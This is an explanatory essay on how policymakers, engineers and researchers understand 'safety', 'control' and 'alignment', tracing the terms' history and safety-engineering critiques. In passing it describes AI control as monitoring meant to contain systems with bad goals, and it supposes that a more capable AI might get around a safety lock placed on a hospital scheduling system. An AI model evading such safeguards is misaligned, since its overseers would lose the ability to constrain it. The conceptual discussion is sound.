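# How audiences understand "safety", "control" and "alignment" in AI policy

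## What do the three words mean, and why might the choice between them matter?

AI safety, AI control and AI alignment are overlapping names for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers first used these terms mostly among themselves, but since about 2023 the words have also appeared in bills, legislative testimony and the names of government institutes. Most people in these audiences knew the words "safety" and "control" long before they heard of AI, and know "alignment", if at all, from car wheels or politics. People who brief officials on AI risk disagree about which word to use. The choice can matter because an official who misunderstands the name of a problem may dismiss it or fund work on a different one.

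A short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum where many people concerned with AI risk write, contains most of the positions on which word to use. Steven Byrnes researches the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). In *Branding*, a brief note on the forum, he gave three reasons for preferring "AGI safety" to "AI alignment". The first is that engineers, politicians, bureaucrats and military leaders "perk up and start nodding and smiling" at "safety", because they know and value safety engineering, whereas people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time do not know what it means. His other two reasons concern accuracy. Much of the field's work is not strictly alignment, he argued. Some researchers study how to confine a system, some study how to limit its tasks or its effects, and others make forecasts. He also found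 "value alignment" misleading when taken literally, since an AI that adopted the human value of love would start falling in love itself, whereas people want it to help them fall in love.

One commenter said that a friend in the AI field had visited Washington and found that military leaders strongly dislike the word "safety". When another reader asked why, one reply was that such people are interested in weapons and in making others unsafe, so they might prefer "alignment", meaning "safe for everyone except our targets". A sceptic doubted that anyone with that much responsibility thinks so crudely. Another commenter compared the problem to gun safety. A person can favour handling guns safely and still oppose a campaign to ban them, and military leaders may hear a call for a ban when a speaker means safe handling. Someone suggested saying "control" to such listeners instead.

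Byrnes answered that he had been thinking of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which "might or might not be representative", and he listed several of its programmes with "safe" in the title. The word has different meanings across these programmes. DARPA (2016) announced Safe Genes as a search for tools to restrict or reverse the spread of engineered genes, and DARPA (2019) described the programme's purpose as reducing the risks of both accidental and intentional misuse. DARPA describes the danger in SafeDocs as attackers hiding malicious code in electronic documents, which many engineers would call a security problem. The word also appears in work closer to operations. Keromytis (2017), in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, a briefing for a DARPA programme that Byrnes did not mention, set the goal of "safe reliable and effective" capabilities for Internet-scale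 action against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. This is evidence against the idea that people who plan hostile operations have no use for the word. It does not refute the friend's story, because DARPA's programme managers are largely scientists and engineers, whom Byrnes expected to like "safety".

### The words as AI researchers use them

**Safety.** *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the widest reading, in which AI safety covers all efforts to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems, and argues that people should weigh these efforts on their merits rather than draw arbitrary lines between them. This reading would include work on both biased hiring tools and AI-designed pathogens. AISafety.info's guide for newcomers, *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, opens with nearly the same definition but adds that the term often refers to existential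 risks, above all human extinction, and that the site uses it that way. Two people can therefore agree on the definition of AI safety but have different dangers in mind.

**Alignment.** AISafety.info defines AI alignment as getting AI to pursue the right goals, but "right" can be read in different ways. Under intent alignment, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel because it misjudged its user's taste. Under value alignment, the system acts on human values more broadly, so an assistant that loyally helps a forger is aligned only in the first sense. *AI Alignment is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes a related split, between "goalcraft" (deciding which goals a system should have) and "aimability" (getting it to stay on whatever goal it has). This distinction matters more than most for a policy audience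 because aimability is a technical question, while legislators may reasonably consider goalcraft part of their job.

**Control.** The "control problem" is an older name for the question of how people can keep authority over AI systems more capable than themselves. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop such a system. The idea is as old as the field. Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment* quotes Alan Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage "take control", and a June 2024 text that lists loss of control of autonomous AI among risks that could end in human extinction. Some researchers now use "AI control" more narrowly, for monitoring and restrictions that limit the damage an AI system can do even if its goals are bad. In that sense, control is a safeguard in case alignment fails, and treating the two words as synonyms would hide this difference.

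### What the words meant already

All three have older senses, and officials are likely to know at least some of them.

| Word | Field | Meaning there |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Engineering | Identifying a system's hazards and reducing their risk to an accepted level |
| Safety | Workplaces | Preventing injury and illness among staff through rules, training and inspection |
| Control | Control engineering | Holding a machine or process near a set value by measuring its output and correcting the error |
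| Control | Armed forces (command and control) | A commander's authority over and direction of assigned forces |
| Control | Diplomacy (arms control) | Agreed limits on weapons, often with means of verification |
| Alignment | Mechanics | Bringing parts such as shafts or wheels into their proper line |
| Alignment | Foreign policy | A state's siding with another state or bloc |
| Alignment | Domestic politics | Agreement with a party, faction or leader |

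Some of these senses help a speaker, because a control engineer already thinks about systems that overshoot or become unstable, and an officer already thinks about who has the authority to stop an operation. But both are used to a controller that understands what it controls, and the control problem arises when the controller lacks that understanding. The political senses of "alignment" raise the question "with whom?", which is also an open question among AI researchers. A listener who thinks of blocs and parties, however, may hear it as a question about loyalty.

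The suggestion to say "control" to people who hear "safety" as a ban on guns has another weakness, which nobody in the exchange raised. Americans usually call the restrictions these people oppose "gun control", so the new word may bring back the association it was supposed to remove.

### What a listener may do with a term

In *Beyond the Buzz*, a commentary on the language of American AI policy, Keller (2024) warns that current AI vocabulary may mean something entirely different to the public than it does to researchers.

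The listener may not know the term. Byrnes reports this about "alignment", and a teacher at Smith College, an American liberal arts college, gives some support in *[Resolved] Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, another LessWrong discussion. The teacher covers the subject in an undergraduate economics course and prefers "AI safety" because they find it far clearer to people new to the issues. This problem is the easiest to fix, because the listener usually knows that something is missing and has no earlier definition to unlearn.

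A listener may also take the term in a sense he already knows. In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about what to call the field, one participant objected that "AI accidents" brought to mind robots crashing into things, and that 90% of robotics would then count as accident prevention. "Alignment" can be misread in the same way. Developments Today's *The Military's AI Alignment Problem* is about incompatible AI tools across the American armed forces and the Pentagon's effort to bring its suppliers to a common baseline, not about the goals of AI systems. The headline may be a deliberate play on words, so it is evidence only that the everyday meaning comes readily to mind in a defence setting. This kind of misunderstanding is harder to notice than ignorance, because the listener believes he has understood. It also casts some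 doubt on Byrnes's first reason, since officials who respond well to "safety" may be thinking of crash tests and hard hats.

In the third case the listener understands the word well enough but takes it as a sign of which political side the speaker is on. *Alignment and Safety, part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, claims that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The essay says this led to some rebranding as "AI security", which usually means protection against attack and misuse. Such signals also occur on the left and among researchers. Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, presents alignment as a speculative Silicon Valley view of safety that neglects bias, misuse and the exploitation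 of labour. *Alignment and Safety, part one* recalls a researcher who worked on alignment but not, in their words, on "that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that this preference might have been reversed five years earlier.

A definition helps a listener who doesn't know the word and, with patience, one for whom it is a misfit. It does little when the word is a camp signal, because the listener is not in doubt about the meaning. The speaker can then change the word, find a messenger the listener trusts, or accept the association and argue past it. The Washington story could be an example of a misfit or a camp signal. Officers who think of safety as protection from harm may find it an odd aim for a weapon, and officers who hear a campaign for restrictions may resent it whatever the definition. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, which argues from the defence side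 under the slogan "Good AI is Safe AI", disputes the belief that safety and performance conflict and that performance must therefore slow down. It assumes that this belief is common, which fits the second explanation better than the first.

Misunderstandings can also have effects beyond a single meeting. The participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion asked whether a student taking a class on AI safety should expect to learn about robot mishaps or the alignment problem, and Keller fears that loose metaphors will produce new AI institutions with ill-defined missions. Practitioners consider other matters more urgent, however. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank priorities for protecting AI systems. Harmonised terminology is one of those priorities, but participants did not rate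 it among the ten most important.

### Changing a word and changing an argument

Framing means presenting a matter so that some aspects of it stand out. A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate gives a patient the same fact as one who cites a 10% death rate, but the patient may well respond differently. Most political framing, however, draws attention to different facts, as when one speaker presents advanced AI as a matter of jobs and another presents it as a matter of bioweapons. A listener who responds differently to the two speakers may have good reason to.

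A wording effect is narrower still, because it is the change in response that the word alone causes when the rest of the message stays the same. Suppose a campaigner stops talking about AI safety and human extinction, starts talking about AI security and foreign spies, and finds that senators return her calls. She has learned that the new message works better, but not that "security" is a better word than "safety", since the senators may be responding only to the mention of spies. To test the word, she would need to give two comparable groups the same description of a proposed institute, calling it the AI Safety Institute for one group and the AI Security Institute for the other.

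"Safety", "control" and "alignment" have different meanings, so a speaker who swaps one for another usually changes what he is asking the listener to worry about. If the listener then responds better, he may be agreeing to something else. Terms for existential risk raise a similar problem. Andrew Critch, in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, recommends "AI x-risk" (short for existential risk) over "long-term AI risk", and "large scale risk" for audiences who do not know the word "existential". "Large scale risk" is easier to understand, but it loses some of the original meaning because it also covers events such as a financial crash.

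### What counts as evidence

Claims about how officials understand these words rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. That evidence is ranked below, roughly from strongest to weakest, by how well it shows how a word affects a listener.

1. A controlled experiment assigns people at random to different versions of a message. If only one word differs, chance aside, the word explains the difference in response. The usual limits are that the participants are members of the public rather than officials, and that they respond once, on a screen.
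2. A survey can establish how many people know a term or dislike it, but not what caused the dislike. A message test, in which people rate alternative messages, may be either a survey or an experiment, depending on its design, and often varies the argument along with the words.
3. An official text, such as a strategy, a statute or the name of a programme, is first-hand evidence of the words an institution has adopted. How its staff react to those words in conversation is another matter.
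4. A practitioner's report comes from someone who was in the room, like the teacher at Smith College. It is direct, but it covers few cases, and the person reporting often has a favourite term.
5. An anecdote is a story at second hand or without particulars.

Which evidence is strongest depends on the question. The text of a defence ministry's rule about weapons is better evidence of what the ministry means by "control" in that rule than any experiment.

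The opening exchange is the weakest evidence on the list. Byrnes generalises about four professions without describing a meeting or a person. The Washington story comes from a commenter who heard it from an unnamed friend, and the friend spoke of "military leaders" without giving their rank, service or number. It is unclear whether the leaders objected to the word itself or to policies they associated with it, and the explanations that followed are guesses by people who were not there. The story is also surprising, which makes it more likely to be repeated than a report that officers had no view on the word. The DARPA titles are better evidence because they are official and easy to check, but they show only how one research agency names its work, not how a general in a briefing would react to the word.

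## How did AI researchers come to use these words?

Researchers have renamed the study of AI risk several times since 2000, often because they disliked how the old name sounded to other people. Papers and web pages from the time show which words they used and when. Their motives are harder to establish, because most accounts come from participants writing years later, whose memories do not always match.

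### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

An early name for the field was "Friendly AI". According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001 it defined Friendly AI as the study of how to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans. This definition concerns what a system does, although the word "friendly" suggests a kind disposition. The term reached computer science students through the 2009 edition of a textbook co-written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, which mentions Friendly AI and the challenges of creating it.

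Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the term "the control problem" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated it as a kind of principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to act in your interest. An estate agent, for example, might rather sell your house quickly than for the best price. In Bostrom's version, the developers are the principal and the AI they build is the agent. The developers might solve the problem by giving the AI suitable motives or by confining it so that its motives matter less.

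Rob Bensinger of MIRI later described how "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" and "the control problem". By 2014, he wrote, Russell and MIRI were each looking for a substitute for "Friendly AI" because the subject was becoming a real field, and neither liked "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began using it publicly. Bensinger wrote elsewhere that MIRI wanted a neutral word with little content of its own, because "Friendliness" made it sound as if the whole problem was giving machines good values. His account is based partly on a brief talk with Yudkowsky. He also reported that Nate Soares, a MIRI colleague, had skimmed the account and said it didn't quite match what he remembered.

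Documents from the time are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In November 2014 Russell wrote, in a comment on an online debate, that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems. MIRI released a paper with "aligning" in its title on 23 December, according to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The dates are also consistent with MIRI having picked up the word from Russell's comment. One participant in the LessWrong discussion that the Smith College teacher contributed to reconstructs the history that way, and notes that the researchers Shapiro and Shachter had published a conference paper on "value alignment" in 2002. Few people cited that paper, and it is not known whether Russell had it in mind.

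When LessWrong readers discussed Russell's comment that November, one of them suggested that MIRI present its subject as "AI goal alignment" to appeal to companies. He argued that they would soon own trading programs that rewrote their own code, and would want proof that the rewritten programs still tried to make them money. He thought an institute that studied how to preserve an AI's goals would interest them more than one concerned with "friendliness" and human extinction, even if the research was the same. He called this "just a branding suggestion", and there is no evidence that MIRI acted on it, but the suggestion anticipated how AI companies would later use the word.

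Yudkowsky (2015) gives the clearest written reasons for choosing "alignment" in *AI alignment*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He wrote that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it, whereas "alignment" was meant to suggest pointing the rocket in the first place. He objected that "AI safety" understates how far good behaviour has to be part of the design. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", he argued, because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. Russell had made a similar point in his November comment, where he compared the problem to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as part of their job.

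Yudkowsky created the page in March 2015 and last updated it in January 2017. The passage about rival names seems to belong to a later revision, so it may be a defence of a choice already made. Bensinger gave a further reason in private correspondence that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, quoted in 2018. Bensinger wanted a term that kept attention on the design of systems, so that people could discuss technical questions without being drawn into debates about bad actors or moral philosophy. "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" did not suit this purpose because people commonly used them to include misuse. This reason concerns conversations among researchers, and a politician may well regard bad actors as the main subject.

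Russell later wrote of "provably beneficial" AI rather than staying with "alignment", and he subtitled his 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. If Bensinger remembers correctly that Russell disliked the phrase "the control problem" in 2014, Russell had changed his mind by the time the book came out.

### One word, several meanings

Bensinger also described a misunderstanding. He wrote that Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" slightly differently, and that each carried their own meaning over to the new word.

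Russell's meaning is easier to document. For him, alignment is a relation between a machine's objective and what people care about. In an essay for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' answers to a common question, he argued that a machine can be excellent at pursuing its objective and still make decisions that look stupid to an ordinary person, if the objective is not well aligned with human values. He proposed that machines learn those values by watching people. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee each morning would learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It would learn how to help serve the owner's values, without coming to want coffee itself.

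MIRI's meaning of "alignment" was unsettled from the start. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, released in December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They listed three challenges: making a system pursue its given goals reliably, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Read this way, alignment covers all three. Yet a few paragraphs later they wrote that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are also aligned with human interests, which makes alignment separate from reliability and error tolerance.

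A year later, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* used "alignment" more narrowly. It compares AI research to a Moon mission. Safety engineers keep the rocket from exploding and the crew alive, while other people choose the landing site. Alignment is the theory needed to steer to the chosen site, which a civilisation with rockets but no calculus would lack. According to the essay, programming a powerful computer to reliably achieve a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, would complete a large share of alignment research. In Russell's sense, the same machine would be a clear failure of alignment, because nobody wants a world full of diamonds.

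On Arbital, Yudkowsky defined alignment as the whole subject of how to develop advanced AI so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". In his drafts, he first called the field "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory". He later kept "AI alignment" for the field and credited Russell with "value alignment problem" as the name of its main subproblem. Bensinger later wrote that MIRI meant the whole technical problem, including limits on what a system can do, which fits the Arbital definition better than the Moon essay does. He also wrote that MIRI's second research agenda, published in July 2016 (Taylor and colleagues, 2016), used "aligned" as shorthand for alignment with the interests of the operators, which is different again. The agenda also quotes Russell's line about objectives that may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", so readers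 could find both meanings in the same text.

Christiano used "control" before he adopted "AI alignment". In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he published essays with titles such as "Scalable AI control", and one on self-improvement "as an AI safety problem". In *The steering problem*, he asked for more precise discussion of "the big-picture problem of AI control", partly because it would give him a better starting point for engaging other researchers. At that stage he used "alignment" for building systems that share human values. He later explained that he changed terms in 2017, after people had expressed concern about "the control problem" and Bensinger had suggested "AI alignment" in an email thread. In an April 2018 essay, he gave his own definition of the new term, in the sense now called intent alignment.

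These meanings can differ widely. Suppose a private hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operating theatres. The manager wants as many profitable operations as possible, and the system tries to arrange that, even though this makes urgent patients with poor insurance wait longer.

- In Christiano's sense the system is aligned, because it is trying to do what its operator wants.
- In Russell's sense it is not aligned, because its objective leaves out something that people value.
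- In Yudkowsky's broad sense it is not aligned either, but engineers could improve matters without touching its objective. If they install a lock that stops the system from moving urgent patients down the list, running it has better results, and building the lock counts as alignment work.

The lock would not change either of the first two verdicts. MIRI was also considering far more capable systems, which might get around such a lock.

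Researchers soon argued about which definition to use. Christiano called the Arbital definition extremely bad because almost everyone who works on AI believes their work leads to good outcomes, so AI ethics and even work on making AI more capable would count as alignment. A critic replied that Christiano's own definition drew attention away from important problems, such as helping people understand their values or protecting those values from manipulation. The critic also worried that when a researcher calls alignment the most urgent problem, the audience may think of the broad definition when the speaker means the narrow one, or the reverse. Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities covertly. Bensinger eventually gave up on a uniform meaning and now recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" wherever the difference matters.

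The word spread anyway. In 2018 a newsletter and a research forum used it in their names, and in 2020 Brian Christian published a popular book called *The Alignment Problem*. AI companies then found a commercial use for alignment techniques. David Krueger, the former research director at the British government's AI institute whose history of "AI safety" the previous section mentioned, describes this change in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French word for "apple" had to write the start of a list of translated fruit and let the model continue it. Alignment techniques made such a model follow plain requests, which turned it into a product. According to Krueger, a problem that most AI researchers had dismissed as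 nonsense became central to their work almost overnight.

The meaning of "alignment" shifted again in the process. Krueger writes that many researchers now use the word for getting a language model to do what they want, whereas the original problem was getting it to *want* to do so. A model can fail to do what they want merely because it lacks the skill. He adds that developers who call a model aligned usually mean that it seems aligned to them, since nobody can yet verify a model's aims. His main complaint is that these confusions all make the situation sound better than it is. This matters more outside the field, because a minister who hears that a company's AI is "well aligned" can't tell which claim the company is making.

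An essay in the online magazine *Reboot* argues that companies present alignment as the grand challenge of preventing extinction, while the work amounts to "building a product that people will pay for". The essay is dismissive of the danger, which Krueger takes seriously, but both hold that the techniques helped companies make a product they could sell.

### "AI safety" widens, and researchers look for other names

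"AI safety" has a separate history. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was writing about "AI safety engineering" by about 2012, but Krueger dates the wider adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and sees it as a bid for respectability. He says people worried about human extinction broadened their subject to include problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, and cites the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. This motive is plausible, because science fiction had made existential risk from AI look unserious, which put some academics off. Most of the relevant research also helped with smaller problems, so it was natural to present it as a way to solve them. Still, this is one participant's interpretation, and Krueger presents it as such.

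Krueger thinks the bid partly succeeded and that its success caused the next difficulty. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the British institute, accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety". Some people had promoted the longer term to undo the dilution of "AI safety". Others had tried to divide the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety, but this grouped research on discrimination with research on car crashes, although different people did the two kinds of work. It also implied that extinction was a distant concern, which Krueger never accepted. For a time, people also used "alignment" to avoid the diluted term. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. He now finds that "AI safety" is again used as shorthand for existential safety, though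 it also covers much else.

People who want an explicit, unambiguous name for the concern still recommend "existential safety" or the shorter "x-safety". The term has a technical flaw because "existential risk" also covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. A speaker who says "existential" to be precise may therefore have to explain that they do not always mean extinction.

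The proposal to speak of "aimability" and "goalcraft" starts from a different complaint, which a writer who posts as Roko explains in *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*. He argues that almost all technical work on alignment is about making AI do what somebody intends, whether or not the intention is good. Because the field has no separate word for choosing goals, he says, researchers drift towards the easier problem, where they can publish measurable progress, and leave the choice of goals to whoever is in charge. He compares "alignment" to a single name for the study of car engines and of where to drive. He thinks many people hear "aligned" as a sophisticated way of saying "good". He mentions Twitter polls in which respondents divided fairly evenly between the two meanings, but he gives no figures, and people who answer such polls are likely to know the jargon already. The polls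 may show that people who follow the debate disagree, but they don't show how people who have never met the term would understand it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum urged people not to call the field AI alignment. The writer, who is not an AI researcher, argued that nobody can align an AI with "human values" when people disagree so deeply about ethics, and that the real aim is to keep AI from killing or dominating humanity. He recommended "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for the technical problem. In support, he cited his own Twitter poll, which asked whether people would want an AI aligned solely with utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. About 30% said yes and 70% said no. He guessed that over two thirds of the respondents were effective altruists or similar, and an older survey had found that 70% of effective altruists identified as utilitarians.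 From this he estimated that more than a quarter of the utilitarians who voted had said no.

The poll gives his conclusion very little support. The respondents were his followers and people who saw the poll through others' accounts, and he did not know any of their ethical views. More importantly, he asked about a moral theory rather than the word "alignment". A person can reject an AI devoted to utilitarianism and have no objection to the term, especially in Christiano's sense, which does not require anyone to choose a moral theory. One reader pointed out that "safety" is open to the same kind of objection. If an AI were certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year, a researcher thinking only of extinction might call it safe, and the public would rightly feel misled.

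### The critics' history

People who study discrimination and other present harms of AI give a different history of "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, begins with conventional safety science, which tries to keep risk below an acceptable threshold while a technology operates normally. He finds this meaning in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, where "safe" systems are also ones that do not discriminate. He finds a second meaning in SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill aimed at AI models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang traces this second meaning to early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and to the transhumanist movement, which hopes to transcend human limits through technology. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines dominate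 people. On this view, a group with its own traditions gave "AI safety" a meaning centred on unlikely disasters, and drew attention away from people whom automated hiring and welfare systems were already harming.

Wang's account reverses Krueger's order of events. In Krueger's, people who feared extinction widened "AI safety" to include ordinary accidents, whereas Wang starts with an ordinary idea of safety and follows the rise of a narrower one. The two accounts are partly about different things, because "safety" was an established word long before these researchers adopted it, while "AI safety" as the name of a research community owes much to them. Wang's two policy texts show that both meanings were in use between 2022 and 2024, but not that one displaced the other. His third example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, suggests that neither did, since it used "safety" in connection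 with civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons.

Wang calls such a word a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different communities can share with a loose common understanding but no agreed precise definition. Krueger and Roko treat vagueness as a fault to correct, but Wang finds it useful because it lets people with different concerns work together on one policy. He also warns that, under the heading of safety, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China can pass as protection against AI disasters, while the possibility that rivalry with China makes such disasters more likely goes undiscussed. Whenever the word is used, he asks "safety for whom?", and he tells researchers who answer "all of humanity" that this leaves out who is being harmed now.

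## What do engineers hear?

Steven Byrnes expected engineers to welcome the phrase "AI safety" because they already value safety engineering. No known survey or interview study asks practising engineers how they define "safety", "control" and "alignment", so his expectation remains untested. Gekker and colleagues interviewed leaders in AI security about what the field should work on first, not about what its words mean. The best evidence is what engineers have written. Safety engineers define their terms in standards, and a few have objected in print to how AI researchers use the same terms.

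### Safety as accepted risk

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's standard for safety engineering. The Department of Defense published the original text as *System Safety* (2012), and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. Civilian industries have their own standards, but the basic ideas are much the same.

The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, reproduces the military definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. No aircraft or power station is safe in this literal sense, so in practice engineers aim for a level of risk that somebody has agreed to accept.

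A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a fuel line that runs too close to a hot exhaust. Risk combines how likely the accident is with how bad it would be. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies these terms to software, using the example of a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She treats the bias as the hazard, rates its severity as "critical" because it could lead to discrimination or incitement that injures several people, and puts its likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten.

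Engineers who follow the military standard go through eight steps. They write down their approach, look for hazards, estimate the risk of each and choose measures to reduce it. They then carry out the measures, check that they worked, obtain a formal decision to accept the remaining risk, and monitor the system for the rest of its life. Acceptable risk is the risk that the responsible authority is willing to accept without further measures, so two authorities could reach different decisions about the same machine.

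Many engineers, especially in Britain, must also make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, by adding precautions until the next one would take far more money, time or trouble than the reduction in risk is worth. A factory owner must buy a cheap guard for a saw even if injuries are already rare, but he need not rebuild the factory to prevent one bruise a decade. The American standard also allows for practical limits. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary for people who buy defence equipment, engineers must reach acceptable risk within constraints of effectiveness, time and cost.

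Somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the usual way of deciding this back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and leave others to decide whether to accept them.

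Assurance means giving other people good reason to believe that a system meets its safety target. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The target may be a number. Under a common scale of "safety integrity levels", for example, a protective device at level 3 must fail less than once in every thousand times it is needed. If a chemical reactor overheats once a year and relies on such a device to cool it, an accident should happen less than once in a thousand years.

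Engineers who use the military standard also give "control" a special meaning. They sort software by how much authority it has over dangerous hardware. According to slides hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, the top category, "autonomous", covers software that controls such hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how thoroughly to examine the software. A safety engineer may therefore hear "AI control" as control *by* the AI, whereas AI researchers mean people's control over it. The misunderstanding is easy to clear up, and the engineer's scale helps explain why more autonomous systems need more scrutiny.

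### Alignment as a requirement

Khlaaf thinks AI researchers have confused safety with something that engineers already have a name for. Trail of Bits, an American security company, published her paper on 7 March 2023, and Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced the company's AI assurance business a week later. The paper reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026, which can make it look newer than it is. Her argument has four steps:

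1. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of the people it serves.
2. Value alignment asks that an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Those values are part of what people want from the system, so alignment is a system requirement.
3. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment. The harm may come from a failure, but it may also come from a system that does exactly what its specification says.
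4. Engineers must therefore derive safety requirements from a separate study of hazards, however good the system's intent. Alignment does not achieve safety, and it is not a kind of safety.

She illustrates the distinction with a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car get into the right lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

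Suppose the car is doing 40 km/h and needs to move right to make a turn. A driver in the right-hand lane is coming up behind at a legal 70 km/h. If she is 12 metres back when the car moves over, she would have to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, even if she reacted instantly, so the car has to stay in its lane and miss the turn. If she is 20 metres back, she would only have to brake at about 1.7, and the car may move over. In the first case the system is working properly even though the passenger does not get what he wanted, whereas a car designed only to satisfy him would have cut in front of her.

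An alignment researcher could object that the passenger also wants to avoid a crash, and that human values include the other driver's life, so a car that cut in would be misaligned as well as unsafe. Khlaaf anticipates this objection and writes that developers who include the avoidance of harm in the specification still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because well-intentioned specifications have unforeseen harmful consequences. This is a good reason not to accept a developer's statement that a model is aligned as evidence that it is safe.

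It is a weaker reason for saying that alignment is not part of safety. Safety engineers routinely turn hazards into requirements, as Khlaaf does with the lane change. If one hazard is that an AI system pursues aims its operators never chose, then meeting the requirement "the system shall try to do what its operators intend" reduces that hazard, and work on meeting it is safety work by her own definition. Her complaint that alignment is "subjective at best" also applies to some extent to safety engineering, where somebody has to decide which effects are undesirable and how much of them to tolerate. The difference is that safety engineers have procedures for making and recording these decisions.

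Byrnes described safety engineering as making sure that systems "robustly do what you want". A safety engineer would accept part of this. Machines that fail to do what their operators want often hurt people, and Khlaaf includes such failures in her definition. But a lift that fails to move half the time is unreliable without being dangerous, and an industrial press can do exactly what its owner wants for twenty years and still crush the fingers of anyone who reaches in. Byrnes's phrase is closer to what engineers call reliability. It also doesn't specify who "you" are, whereas safety engineering is largely about protecting people who never asked for the system, such as other drivers on the road. An engineer who likes the phrase "AI safety" may therefore expect a list of hazards and a level of accepted risk, and lose patience with a speaker who has neither.

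Khlaaf distinguishes security engineering from safety engineering by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from hostile parts of the world. In computer security, a "red team" stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for people who try to get harmful output from a model, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. A security engineer who hears that a model has passed red-teaming may take this as evidence about the company's defences, which the exercise didn't test.

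### The charge of "safety revisionism"

In 2025 Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, used this distinction to accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". They meant that these groups borrow the terms of safety engineering but replace its methods with vaguer ones, which helps AI enter military use at a lower standard than other technologies have to meet.

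One of their main examples is the safety case. They object that Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous AI capabilities uses a safety case to set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. Engineers first set the target by deciding how much risk is tolerable, then use a safety case to argue that the system meets it. They also criticise developers who promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it must be. An official who knows the older meaning of "safety case" may approve such a system, assuming that somebody has done the usual analysis.

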